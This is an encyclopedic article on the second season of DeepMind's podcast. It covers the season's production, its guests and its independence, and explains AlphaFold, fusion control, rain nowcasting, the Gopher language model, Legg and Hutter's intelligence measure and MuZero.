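# DeepMind: The Podcast, Season 2 (2022): AlphaFold, language models, reinforcement learning and the road to AGI

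## How the season was made and who speaks in it

*DeepMind: The Podcast* is a documentary series about artificial intelligence, presented by the mathematician Hannah Fry and commissioned by DeepMind, the London research laboratory whose work it describes. The second season's nine episodes came out between 25 January and 15 March 2022. They cover protein biology, language models, robots, weather forecasting and the laboratory's central ambition, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. The last episode came out more than eight months before ChatGPT, so the season records the leaders of a major laboratory talking about AGI before most of the public had any reason to think about it.

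Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In early 2022 it was a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and was separate from Google Brain, Alphabet's other large AI research group. Alphabet merged the two into Google DeepMind in 2023.

The podcast began in August 2019 with an eight-episode season. In the company's launch post, *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*, Fildes and Christie (2019) explained that people at talks and festivals kept asking the same questions, such as whether AI is safe and what it is for, and that staff could not meet everyone who asked. They wanted to reach curious listeners with no technical background. They also thought that people heard a lot about the promise and risks of AI but "surprisingly little about how AI research is done", so they started from what researchers do all day. Fry spent twelve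 months choosing topics with them. In 2019 Fildes and Christie did not know whether there would be a second season. By 2022 Fry was a professor in the mathematics of cities at University College London, a regular BBC presenter and the author of *Hello World*, a book about living with algorithms.

### The nine episodes

The dates below come from the podcast's feed, as reproduced in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Google DeepMind*. The names come from DeepMind's official episode notes, which list each episode's interviewees, credits and reading. Guests from outside DeepMind are in italics.

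| No. | Title | Date (2022) | Subject | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A breakthrough unfolds | 25 Jan | AlphaFold and protein structure | Demis Hassabis, John Jumper, Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, Sasha Brown, *Charles Mowbray*, *Monique Wasuna*, *John McGeehan* |
| 2 | Speaking of intelligence | 25 Jan | Large language models | Geoffrey Irving, Chris Dyer, Angeliki Lazaridou, Lisa Anne Hendricks, Laura Weidinger |
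| 3 | Better together | 1 Feb | Cooperation between AI systems and with people | Thore Graepel, Kevin McKee, Doina Precup, Laura Weidinger |
| 4 | Let's get physical | 8 Feb | Robotics, and whether intelligence needs a body | Raia Hadsell, Viorica Patraucean, Jan Humplik, Akhil Raju, Doina Precup |
| 5 | The road to AGI | 15 Feb | AGI, trial-and-error learning, the game-playing system MuZero | Shane Legg, Doina Precup, David Silver, Jackson Broshear |
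| 6 | AI for science | 16 Feb | Genomics, fusion, mathematics, wildlife | Demis Hassabis, Pushmeet Kohli, Sarah Jane Dunn, *Meredith Palmer* |
| 7 | Me, myself and AI | 22 Feb | Synthetic voices, rain forecasts, football | Demis Hassabis, Raia Hadsell, Karl Tuyls, Zach Gleicher, Jackson Broshear, *Niall Robinson* |
| 8 | Fair for all | 1 Mar | Bias, misuse and representation | Sasha Brown, William Isaac, Shakir Mohamed, Kevin McKee, Obum Ekeke |
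| 9 | The promise of AI | 15 Mar | AGI and its consequences | Demis Hassabis |

A few terms recur throughout. Protein structure prediction means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Research groups test their methods at CASP, a blind trial held every two years, by predicting structures that other scientists have measured but not yet published. A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the highest numerical score, called the reward, over time. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, not just what its reward or instructions literally specify.

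### From interviews to episodes

The season involved six months of recording and more than thirty original interviews, according to DeepMind's trailer notes of January 2022. It runs to a little over five hours. Most of it is narrated documentary with short stretches of interview, in which Fry visits the robotics laboratory, hears a synthetic copy of her own voice and goes on a virtual safari in the Serengeti. Only the finale gives a whole episode to one guest. The conversation is an "extended interview", as DeepMind describes it in the notes, but the episode is the shortest of the nine, at thirty and a half minutes.

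The editing affects how disagreements come across. *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), a set of timestamped quotations that a listener posted on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, includes an example from episode 5. Fry introduces the view of David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, that reinforcement learning alone might lead to AGI. She then says that not everyone at DeepMind agrees and brings in Raia Hadsell, the director of robotics, who asks where a reward rich enough to teach everything would come from. Fry takes that question to Silver, who answers that almost any reward might do if the environment is complex enough. In the excerpt, the two researchers never address each other, and Hadsell does not respond to Silver's answer.

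The production company Whistledown made the programmes, with Dan Hardoon as series producer and David Prest as editor. The podcast's Webby Awards entry credits DeepMind's Jon Fildes as commissioner and executive producer. It also lists Jon Steinback, DeepMind's head of creative and marketing, and Fry, who is described as a freelancer.

### Thirty-one names

The notes name 31 different interviewees, 26 of whom worked at DeepMind. Hassabis is in four of the nine episodes and Doina Precup is in three.

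The five outsiders all had a working connection with the company's systems. Charles Mowbray and Monique Wasuna came from the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit that develops treatments for illnesses the drug industry tends to neglect, and John McGeehan came from the Centre for Enzyme Innovation at the University of Portsmouth. All three appear in the AlphaFold episode as scientists with a use for predicted protein structures. Meredith Palmer, an ecologist at Princeton, had written a post on machine learning in ecology with three co-authors, including Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of science. The American Mathematical Society's *Diving into the DeepMind podcast* (2019) mentions it among the company's blog posts. Niall Robinson worked at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, which collaborated with DeepMind on forecasting rain. People in this position can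 say whether a tool helped them, but they are less well placed to judge whether a rival method would have done as well, and they have little reason to raise the question.

Three of the outside speakers are in episode 1, one is in episode 6 and one is in episode 7, all episodes about applications. The episodes on language models, cooperation, robotics, AGI and ethics list no outside speakers, and no episode lists a critic of the company. This is oddest in episode 8, where all five interviewees worked for a company that builds AI, although the episode's notes open with the principle that AI "needs to benefit everyone, not just those who build it".

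In 2019, DeepMind's Fildes and Christie acknowledged that the first season "mostly features our own staff". They called this a practical decision that made interviews easier to record, and asked listeners whether the series should look beyond the company. Season 1's notes list 23 people, including three outsiders: an eye doctor whose hospital was working with DeepMind, and two chess players who had written a book about the company's program AlphaZero, with an introduction by Hassabis. Season 2 had five outsiders among 31 people, so the balance hardly changed.

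The episodes' reading lists offer a wider range of views than their guests do. The language episode's list links to the BBC lectures of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of capable AI. The ethics episode's list includes "AI, Ain't I a Woman?", Joy Buolamwini's spoken-word piece about systems that fail to recognise prominent black women, and a report on an image tool that turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. The links lead to criticism that listeners would otherwise hear, if at all, only from Fry or DeepMind's own researchers.

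### What "Commissioned by DeepMind" means

Each set of credits ends with those words. DeepMind was the client, its employees held the executive producer's role, and the subjects were its own projects. It is unclear from the credits who had the final say over the edit. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold and that Hassabis also runs, had a related commercial interest and features the first episode on its website.

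None of this makes the science wrong, and other researchers can check the published papers behind most of the systems in the season. The commission matters more for judgements in which the company has a stake, such as how close AGI is, how much a result changes its field, or whether a laboratory racing to build something can be relied on to stop. Outside guests would have been most useful on those subjects, but there are none.

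Fry does ask hard questions, though. The robotics episode discusses why so many robot demonstrations are, in the notes' phrase, "faking it", an awkward subject inside a robotics laboratory. In the final episode she asks Hassabis what he worries about when he lies awake, whether society is ready for AGI, and whether DeepMind has a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". He says that he worries about what people will do with AI on the way to AGI, that society is not ready yet, and that a pause is "potentially" right as systems approach a grey zone. These are substantial admissions for a chief executive to make on his own company's programme, but they go by quickly, with all three questions coming within 66 seconds according to the LessWrong timestamps.

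Readers of that post raised questions that an independent guest might have asked. They wanted to know whether Hassabis meant a worldwide pause or only one at DeepMind, and why, if the safety work was so pressing, he would wait for the grey zone before assembling the mathematicians. One commenter doubted that he would have the power to stop Google. Fry may have pressed some of these points in passages that the excerpts leave out or in unaired tape, but the format gave nobody else the chance to do so.

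### Reception

DeepMind called the podcast "chart-topping" in its press release for the season, which Podnews carried, and "award-nominated" in its episode listings. It did not name the chart in the release, and it had already called Season 1 "award-nominated" without naming the award.

Season 2 won at the Lovie Awards, a European prize for internet work. The Lovies' *Best Branded Podcast or Segment* (2022) lists it as a winner with the marks "g" and "PL", which appear to stand for Gold and People's Lovie. According to the awards' announcement of 2 November 2022, members of an academy choose the main winners, while the public votes online for the People's Lovie. The category is for podcasts that a brand pays for, and another gold in it went to a series made for the robot manufacturer ABB. The Webby Awards, the larger international equivalent, nominated the podcast twice in 2023, in science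 and education and in technology, where it also competed with shows that were not branded.

There is much less independent criticism. The American Mathematical Society's blog and Freethought Blogs' *New podcast recommendation* (2019) both welcomed the podcast warmly, but they covered Season 1 and consisted partly of DeepMind's own description of it. No press review of Season 2 has surfaced. The LessWrong thread is the most searching written response to the season, and its readers cared far more about AI risk than about the quality of the programmes. The few listener reviews on Apple Podcasts are glowing; one person who had played both seasons over a couple of weeks praised how clearly Fry explained the progress.

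The available audience figures are incomplete. Castbox, one of many podcast apps, shows 50,988 plays for the first two seasons combined. An undated snapshot of the finale's YouTube page shows 30,451 views. Podnews gives the whole show, including later seasons, an average rating of 4.9 from 1,563 ratings. They show that the season found an audience, but give little indication of its size.

### The written record

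The season is available mainly as audio. The written sources are the episode notes, the company's announcements and the LessWrong excerpts from episodes 5 and 9, but no full transcript has been found. Some of the speakers in those two episodes can therefore be quoted. For the other seven, the notes name the participants and the subject, and the papers and posts in the reading lists are the best written guide to the work.

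The notes don't list Hadsell for episode 5, although she speaks in the excerpts from it, so they could also have left an outside speaker off another episode. They misspell the surnames of Tunyasuvunakool and Hendricks, and they date AlphaFold's breakthrough to December 2019, a year too early.

### After 2022

The podcast then paused for more than two years. It returned on 14 August 2024, with Fry still presenting, as a series of long interviews, now filmed and usually with one guest. Google DeepMind still commissions it. Several people from the first two seasons have returned, including Legg, who appeared in December 2025 in "The Arrival of AGI", an episode whose notes link to "The road to AGI". In November 2026, Google DeepMind added two conversations to its listing, one with Koray Kavukcuoglu, a guest from 2019 who had since become Google's chief AI architect, and one with two neuroscience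 researchers, Maria Eckstein and Kim Stachenfeld.

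## AlphaFold and the other scientific work

The season opens with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. When the company announced its results in 2020, Hassabis called it the most significant thing DeepMind had done "in terms of real-world impact". Episode 1, "A breakthrough unfolds", tells the story through project leader John Jumper, Hassabis and several scientists who hoped to use the predictions.

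### Why protein shapes are hard to find

Proteins carry out most of a cell's tasks, such as copying DNA and moving ions in and out of nerves. The cell builds each protein from twenty kinds of amino acids, linked in a chain in the order its DNA specifies. The chain then folds, sometimes within milliseconds, and its final shape largely determines what it does. Jumper likes to compare the folding to a flat-pack bookshelf assembling itself when the box opens.

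Laboratories can read the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply, but measuring its shape is slow. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers have to get the protein to form a crystal, which can take years. They then fire X-rays at the crystal and work out the positions of the atoms from the scattered rays. This is usually done at a synchrotron, a machine that can be as big as a small town. In Science Friday's *How Alphafold Has Changed Biology Research, 5 Years On* (2025), Jumper said one structure typically costs $100,000 and takes a doctoral student a year or more. When DeepMind announced its result in *AlphaFold* (2020), the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, held about 170,000 entries, while biologists knew the sequences of 180 million proteins.

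The chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in his 1972 Nobel lecture that a protein's sequence should fully determine its shape, which meant that a computer might be able to calculate the shape. Trying every possibility is hopeless, since by one estimate a typical protein could take on 10^300 shapes. Simulating the physics takes too much computing power even for proteins of moderate size. Evolution offered a better clue, because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart on the chain. According to *Starting at Go*, a review of the field, researchers had begun turning to statistical methods of this kind by about 2010.

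### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind's first AlphaFold came first in 2018 at CASP, the blind trial of methods for predicting protein structure. It used a type of neural network from image recognition to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate program then assembled a shape that fitted those distances. The team could not improve this design much further, so it built a new system, usually called AlphaFold 2, that produces the shape directly. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the new system.

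AlphaFold starts with the protein's sequence. Standard tools search databases for related proteins in other organisms and line up their sequences in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. If laboratories have already measured the shapes of a few relatives, the system can use those too. It also sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, which comes to 90,000 entries for a protein 300 amino acids long. Each entry holds the system's developing estimate of how those two amino acids sit in relation to each other.

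Both tables then pass through 48 layers of a network called the Evoformer. Each layer uses linked changes among the related proteins to revise the pair estimates, and uses the pair estimates to adjust how much weight different parts of the evolutionary table get. The Evoformer also processes the pairs in triangles, because the distances have to be consistent in three dimensions. If A is 5 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A and C cannot be 20 units apart.

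The next stage, the structure module, turns these estimates into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle that can move and rotate freely. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves them into place over eight rounds, according to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*. Real amino acids are firmly joined to their neighbours, but the module can break the chain during this process, which lets it adjust every part of the protein at once. In an intact chain, a small turn at one joint would swing everything beyond it.

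The system then feeds its results back into the network and repeats the calculation, a step called recycling. To see how the prediction developed, Jumper and colleagues trained extra modules to read out a provisional shape after each layer, which gave them 192 snapshots over four passes. For some proteins, the predicted shape settled within the first few layers. For ORF8, a difficult coronavirus protein, it kept changing for nearly the full depth of the network.

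AlphaFold outputs coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, with a confidence score for each amino acid. Biologists can use the score to see which parts of a prediction to distrust. Its correlation with actual accuracy was 0.76 across 10,795 protein chains, so it is a useful but imperfect guide. Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on a single graphics processor, plus the time for the database search.

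The team trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by April 2018. They used a trained version to predict shapes for about 356,000 further sequences, then trained the final network from scratch on a mixture of measured structures and those predictions. The main training signal compares the whole predicted shape with the true one from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn. Jumper considers it one of the early breakthroughs.

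Many outsiders credited AlphaFold 2's success to a mathematical property that makes part of the network unaffected by how the protein is rotated in space. Jumper rejected that explanation in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026). He said AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 points higher than its predecessor on CASP's 100-point scale, and removing this feature lowered the score by only two or two and a half points. Removing almost any other single component also had a small effect. He described the system as a collection of medium-sized improvements, many of which drew on specific knowledge of proteins, and called it the opposite of the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods with more data and computing power beat human expertise.

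### The CASP14 test and its date

CASP14 ran from May to July 2020. The organisers released the sequences of about 100 proteins or parts of proteins, and around 100 teams had several weeks to predict each shape. Independent scientists who did not know which team had made each prediction then compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. DeepMind was "group 427", but its entries were so accurate that one assessor, the evolutionary biologist Andrei Lupas, guessed whose they were. He told this to Ewen Callaway, whose news story for *Nature* also ran in Scientific American as *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*.

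Jumper and colleagues reported that AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The researchers calculated the error by laying the predicted backbone over the measured one and leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of positions, which can contain real prediction mistakes as well as flaws in the experiment. In its announcement, DeepMind gave a higher average error of about 1.6 ångströms.

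AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 on CASP's scale, which roughly measures the percentage of amino acids close to their correct positions. A score of about 90 is informally considered as good as an experimental result, and AlphaFold passed that mark on around two-thirds of the targets. Its median on the hardest group of proteins was 87.

One competitor, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, told Callaway that an unusually easy set of proteins might have helped AlphaFold, though he thought it unlikely. DeepMind's later test supports his view. On 3,144 newly released protein chains with no close match in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. That is worse than at CASP, but the test covered whole chains, where mistakes in how the parts pack together count heavily.

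The episode notes mistakenly give the date as December 2019, months before the trial began, and Isomorphic Labs repeats the error on its page for the episode. The correct date is 30 November 2020, when the organisers released the results in CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). The notes also credit a *Nature* headline with the phrase "It will change everything", which came from Lupas. He had reason to be enthusiastic, because his laboratory had spent a decade trying to work out the structure of one bacterial protein and AlphaFold's model gave them the answer in half an hour.

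### What "solved" left out

According to the notes, AlphaFold "solved" the protein-folding problem. Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers of the CASP test, was more careful in its announcement, saying the problem was "largely solved for single proteins" and describing groups of proteins working together as the next task. Jumper and colleagues likewise wrote of solving the structure prediction "component" of the folding problem.

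AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds into it. The network learned from finished structures, and its calculation starts with every amino acid at the same point, which never happens in a real protein. The intermediate shapes it produces are steps in a computation, so they are not evidence of how a protein folds in a cell.

AlphaFold 2 also captures little of how proteins move. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, but the system is designed to predict the one most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Other proteins have floppy stretches with no fixed shape to predict. Doctors also can't simply enter a patient's mutation and see the damage, because, as Jumper has acknowledged, the system is "not sensitive to single amino acid changes". This is a serious limitation for medicine, where a single change can cause a disease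 on its own.

Accuracy also fell sharply when the database search found fewer than about 30 related sequences, as can happen with fast-evolving viruses. It was lower, too, for proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins. AlphaFold 2 dealt only with proteins, so it could not show where a drug molecule would attach.

### What the scientists in episode 1 wanted

Charles Mowbray and Monique Wasuna of the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative were looking for new treatments. A predicted structure can help researchers guess, at an early stage, which part of a parasite's protein a drug might block. John McGeehan's centre in Portsmouth studies enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The episode's reading list includes a report on bacteria that eat PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. Engineers who know an enzyme's shape can make better guesses about which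 amino acids to change.

Both hopes depended on more than knowing a protein's structure. Asked about drugs from AI in November 2025, Jumper told Science Friday that there were rapid advances but "not yet drugs". The same month, he named plastic-degrading enzymes among the things protein designers still dream of making. Even an enzyme with the correct shape may be useless because it works too slowly, fails after too few rounds of the reaction or causes unwanted reactions.

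Biologists took up the predictions much faster than Jumper had expected. In the summer of 2021, DeepMind published the AlphaFold 2 code and a first database, which Jumper recalled as containing about 400,000 structures. In July 2022, four months after the season ended, it expanded the database to cover nearly all catalogued proteins, more than 200 million. Jumper recalled one scientist asking online how DeepMind had obtained a structure that the scientist had not yet published.

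He told that story when he returned to the podcast on 28 November 2025, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2025). His best example of the system's use was two research groups' search for the sperm protein that attaches to the egg. There were about 2,000 candidates, and measuring each would have taken a year, so the groups used AlphaFold to test each one against the known egg proteins. Both identified the same protein. They confirmed the result in the laboratory, where sperm with the protein removed or altered still approached the egg but did not fertilise it.

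### AlphaFold 3, the Nobel Prize and drugs

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, can model proteins together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, including drugs. Many of these have no evolutionary history for a network to draw on, so the designers cut back the processing of related sequences and relied more on geometry. They also replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which learns to recover a precise arrangement of atoms from a blurred one. This made it easier to handle different kinds of molecule but made the system more likely to invent structures. Jumper warned that AlphaFold 3's mistakes can be plausible, whereas AlphaFold 2's often "look stupid". Users therefore need the confidence scores more than before.

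In the same year Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for computational protein design.

Jumper has been modest about what AlphaFold means for medicine. He told Fry in 2025 that a new drug costs about $1 billion, some ten thousand times as much as determining a protein structure, so finding structures cannot be the main obstacle. Developers also need to know which protein to target, and for Alzheimer's disease they are still unsure whether the best-known suspected protein is a cause or a symptom. The drug then has to reach the right place in the body without poisoning the patient, and about 90% of candidates fail in clinical trials. Jumper estimated that AlphaFold had made structural biology as a whole perhaps 5% or 10% faster. That is a large gain for one piece of software, but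 far less than the transformation of medicine that the episode notes suggested was possible.

Isomorphic Labs is trying to close the gap using AlphaFold 3 and newer tools. Its drug candidates were "now entering clinical trials" in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026). The trials will be a much harder test of AlphaFold's medical promise than CASP was, because they measure whether patients get better.

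### Fusion, rain and the rest of episodes 6 and 7

Episode 6 came out on Wednesday 16 February 2022, a day after episode 5, while every other episode came out on a Tuesday. DeepMind presumably chose the date because *Nature* published one of the projects the episode covers that day. Degrave, Felici, Buchli and colleagues described the project in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion reactor that uses magnets to hold plasma, a gas too hot for any solid container. The Swiss tokamak in the study has 19 magnetic coils, and engineers normally design several separate controllers to keep the plasma in position and in shape.

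DeepMind trained a single neural network, by trial and error in a simulator, to control the magnetic coils that confine the plasma in a fusion reactor. The researchers then ran it on the real reactor, where it adjusted the coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several different shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. This was an advance in control, and it gives fusion researchers a quicker way to try new shapes. It did not address the larger problem of getting more energy out of a reactor than goes in.

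The rain forecasts in episode 7 had a more immediate use. Conventional weather models are weak over the next hour or two, when people need to know exactly where a downpour will fall. In *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (2021), Ravuri and colleagues trained a network to continue a sequence of radar images for up to 90 minutes. Earlier neural networks tended to average possible outcomes into a blurred forecast. DeepMind trained its network alongside a second one that learned to distinguish the forecasts from real radar. Deepfakes are also made this way, which is why the episode notes mention "deepfake" technology. More than 50 Met Office forecasters compared the new method with two rivals and ranked it first in 89% of cases. They knew what a useful forecast looks like, but the Met Office was also DeepMind's partner in the research, and Niall Robinson,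 the episode's outside guest, co-wrote the paper.

The two episodes also cover tactical research with Liverpool Football Club, the use of AI to study wildlife in the Serengeti, and WaveNet, which generates synthetic speech and has helped people with speech difficulties regain their voices.

### After the grand challenge

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival AI company, and both employers confirmed it. 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Financial Times* report, adds that nearly a quarter of the original paper's full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Others had moved to Isomorphic Labs or to projects on enzymes, fusion, genomics and Gemini, Google's family of language models.

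Biologists have lost less than the headline of Moon (2026), *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, suggests. The database and prediction server are still available, and independent groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, CASP's co-founder John Moult said that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could clearly show whether it had succeeded, and then succeeded. But he said that problems such as how proteins change shape and bind other molecules "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

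Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and told staff he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

Pushmeet Kohli, the head of science whom Fry met in episode 6, told the *Financial Times* that after nine years of organising projects around single grand challenges, the company was putting more effort into systems that use Gemini to help scientists and eventually to automate parts of their work. Jumper had described the difficulty with this plan to Fry in 2025. A language model could easily run AlphaFold as a tool, he said, but nobody yet knew how to build one that understood protein structures as well as AlphaFold does and could also draw on the whole biological literature.

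## Language and reward as routes to general intelligence

Fry explores two possible routes to AGI: learning to predict text, in episode 2, and learning by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, in episode 5. DeepMind had a leading example of each in the language model Gopher, announced in December 2021, and MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go without access to the rules.

### Predicting the next word

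A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Suppose a document begins "The kettle began to". The model might give "boil" a probability of 60%, "whistle" 20% and "sing" 1%, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. If the next word in the document is "whistle", training adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to make "whistle" slightly more probable next time. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 2.3 bits at 20% and would be 1 bit at 50%. To write something new, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

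The training needs no human labels, so almost any document can be used. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models this way, ranging from 44 million parameters to 280 billion in the largest, Gopher. Each learned from 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, taken from web pages, books, news and computer code. All five of episode 2's guests co-wrote the paper.

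Gopher beat the best published language-model result on 100 of the 124 tasks that allowed a comparison. On high-school reading tests it scored 71.6%, against 47.9% for the previous best. On a set of exams in 57 subjects it scored 60%, compared with 43.9% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. Competitive forecasters had not expected a model to reach 60% until some time between June 2022 and June 2023.

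Because all six models learned from the same data, the researchers could also isolate the effect of size. Gopher did more than 25% better than the best of the smaller models on 79 of 152 tasks. The gains were large in medicine, science and the humanities, and small in mathematics, logic and common sense. Gopher did worse than a smaller model in high-school mathematics and abstract algebra. In fact-checking, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from those the evidence could not settle. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that the larger models knew more facts but did not understand misinformation more deeply. For some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning, they thought it "unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs".

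In its notes to episode 2, *Speaking of intelligence* (2022), DeepMind asks whether teaching a computer about language "is enough" for AGI. There is a decent case that it might be, because people can put many problems into words, and a model that predicts the answers well has to learn a good deal about the subject. But as the Gopher researchers pointed out, prediction is an indirect way to learn a task, because the model learns to predict everything in a document, not just the parts that matter to its users. An older system with less than a thousandth of Gopher's parameters scored above 90% on the same high-school reading tests after training specifically for that task. Gopher was impressive because it could attempt so many tasks, but the reasoning results suggested that more text and more parameters would not be enough for all of them.

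### A definition of intelligence built on reward

The reading lists for episodes 2 and 5 both include *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which Shane Legg co-wrote before he co-founded DeepMind. The paper defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with.

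The agent and environment interact in a repeating loop, in which the environment sends an observation and a reward and the agent responds with an action. Reinforcement learning uses the same loop. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good learner will notice after a while and change its guess.

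Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

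An agent therefore gets a high score by earning reward in many environments, especially simple ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very badly because it could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions have earned reward would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), published when Legg was already at DeepMind, acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test was "not straightforward".

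The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify it with Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation that fits. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, most people would say 10 comes next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simplicity may be sensible when an agent has to guess, but it does not follow that simple environments are the ones people most need a machine to handle.

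The formula also does not measure whether a goal is worth pursuing. The environment supplies the reward, and an agent that is very good at earning it counts as intelligent whatever the reward is for. Much of the later argument about reward is about this omission.

### How MuZero plans

MuZero is the main system in DeepMind's *The road to AGI* (2022). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead in chess and Go by using the rules to work out the position after each possible move. But David Silver told the BBC in *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube* that the real world is messy and "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works". MuZero instead learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan.

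Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built the system from three learned functions. In Go, one planning step works like this:

1. The representation function takes the recent board positions and turns them into a hidden state, a block of numbers that serves as MuZero's summary of the situation.
2. The prediction function reads the hidden state and gives a probability for each move, along with a value, which estimates how the game is likely to end.
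3. The search picks a promising move to consider. The dynamics function takes the hidden state and that move, and produces a new hidden state and any immediate reward.
4. The prediction function reads the new hidden state, and the search can go one move deeper.

MuZero ran 800 of these simulations for each move in a board game and 50 for each decision in an Atari game. The search returns to promising lines more often, and MuZero tends to choose the move it has explored most. Later, training compares the predicted rewards with the rewards that followed, the predicted values with the results of play, and the predicted moves with those the search preferred, then adjusts all three functions together.

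This training only requires the hidden state to hold what helps predict the reward, the value and the next move. The hidden state therefore doesn't have to look like a Go board, and the network doesn't model irrelevant details such as the background of a video game.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. Across 57 Atari games, it set a new record for average performance and beat the previous best system in 42 of them. Planning helped less in Atari than in Go. Extra search improved the Atari results only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. The design also assumed that each action has one definite result, and it did not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

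### From board games to YouTube

Four days before episode 5 came out, DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) announced that the system was helping to compress videos on YouTube. A video encoder must set how heavily to compress each frame. If it uses too much of its data allowance on someone talking quietly in the first half of a video, it will have too little left for a football match in the second half. MuZero chose a compression setting from 0 to 255 for each frame in turn.

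In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) tested MuZero on 3,062 five-second clips. It needed an average of 6.28% less data than the encoder's standard method for the same picture quality. On part of YouTube's live traffic, the average reduction was 4%, which is useful at YouTube's size. Google DeepMind later extended the work to decisions about how the encoder groups frames (Google DeepMind, 2023).

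MuZero's learning algorithm carried over from games to video, but the researchers had to invent a new reward. They wanted good pictures within a size limit, and a standard way of combining the two aims was difficult to tune and gave poor results. Instead, they gave MuZero +1 after encoding a clip if it had done better than its running average on that clip, and −1 if it had done worse. The comparison was based first on whether the file was too big, and on picture quality only once the size was under control.

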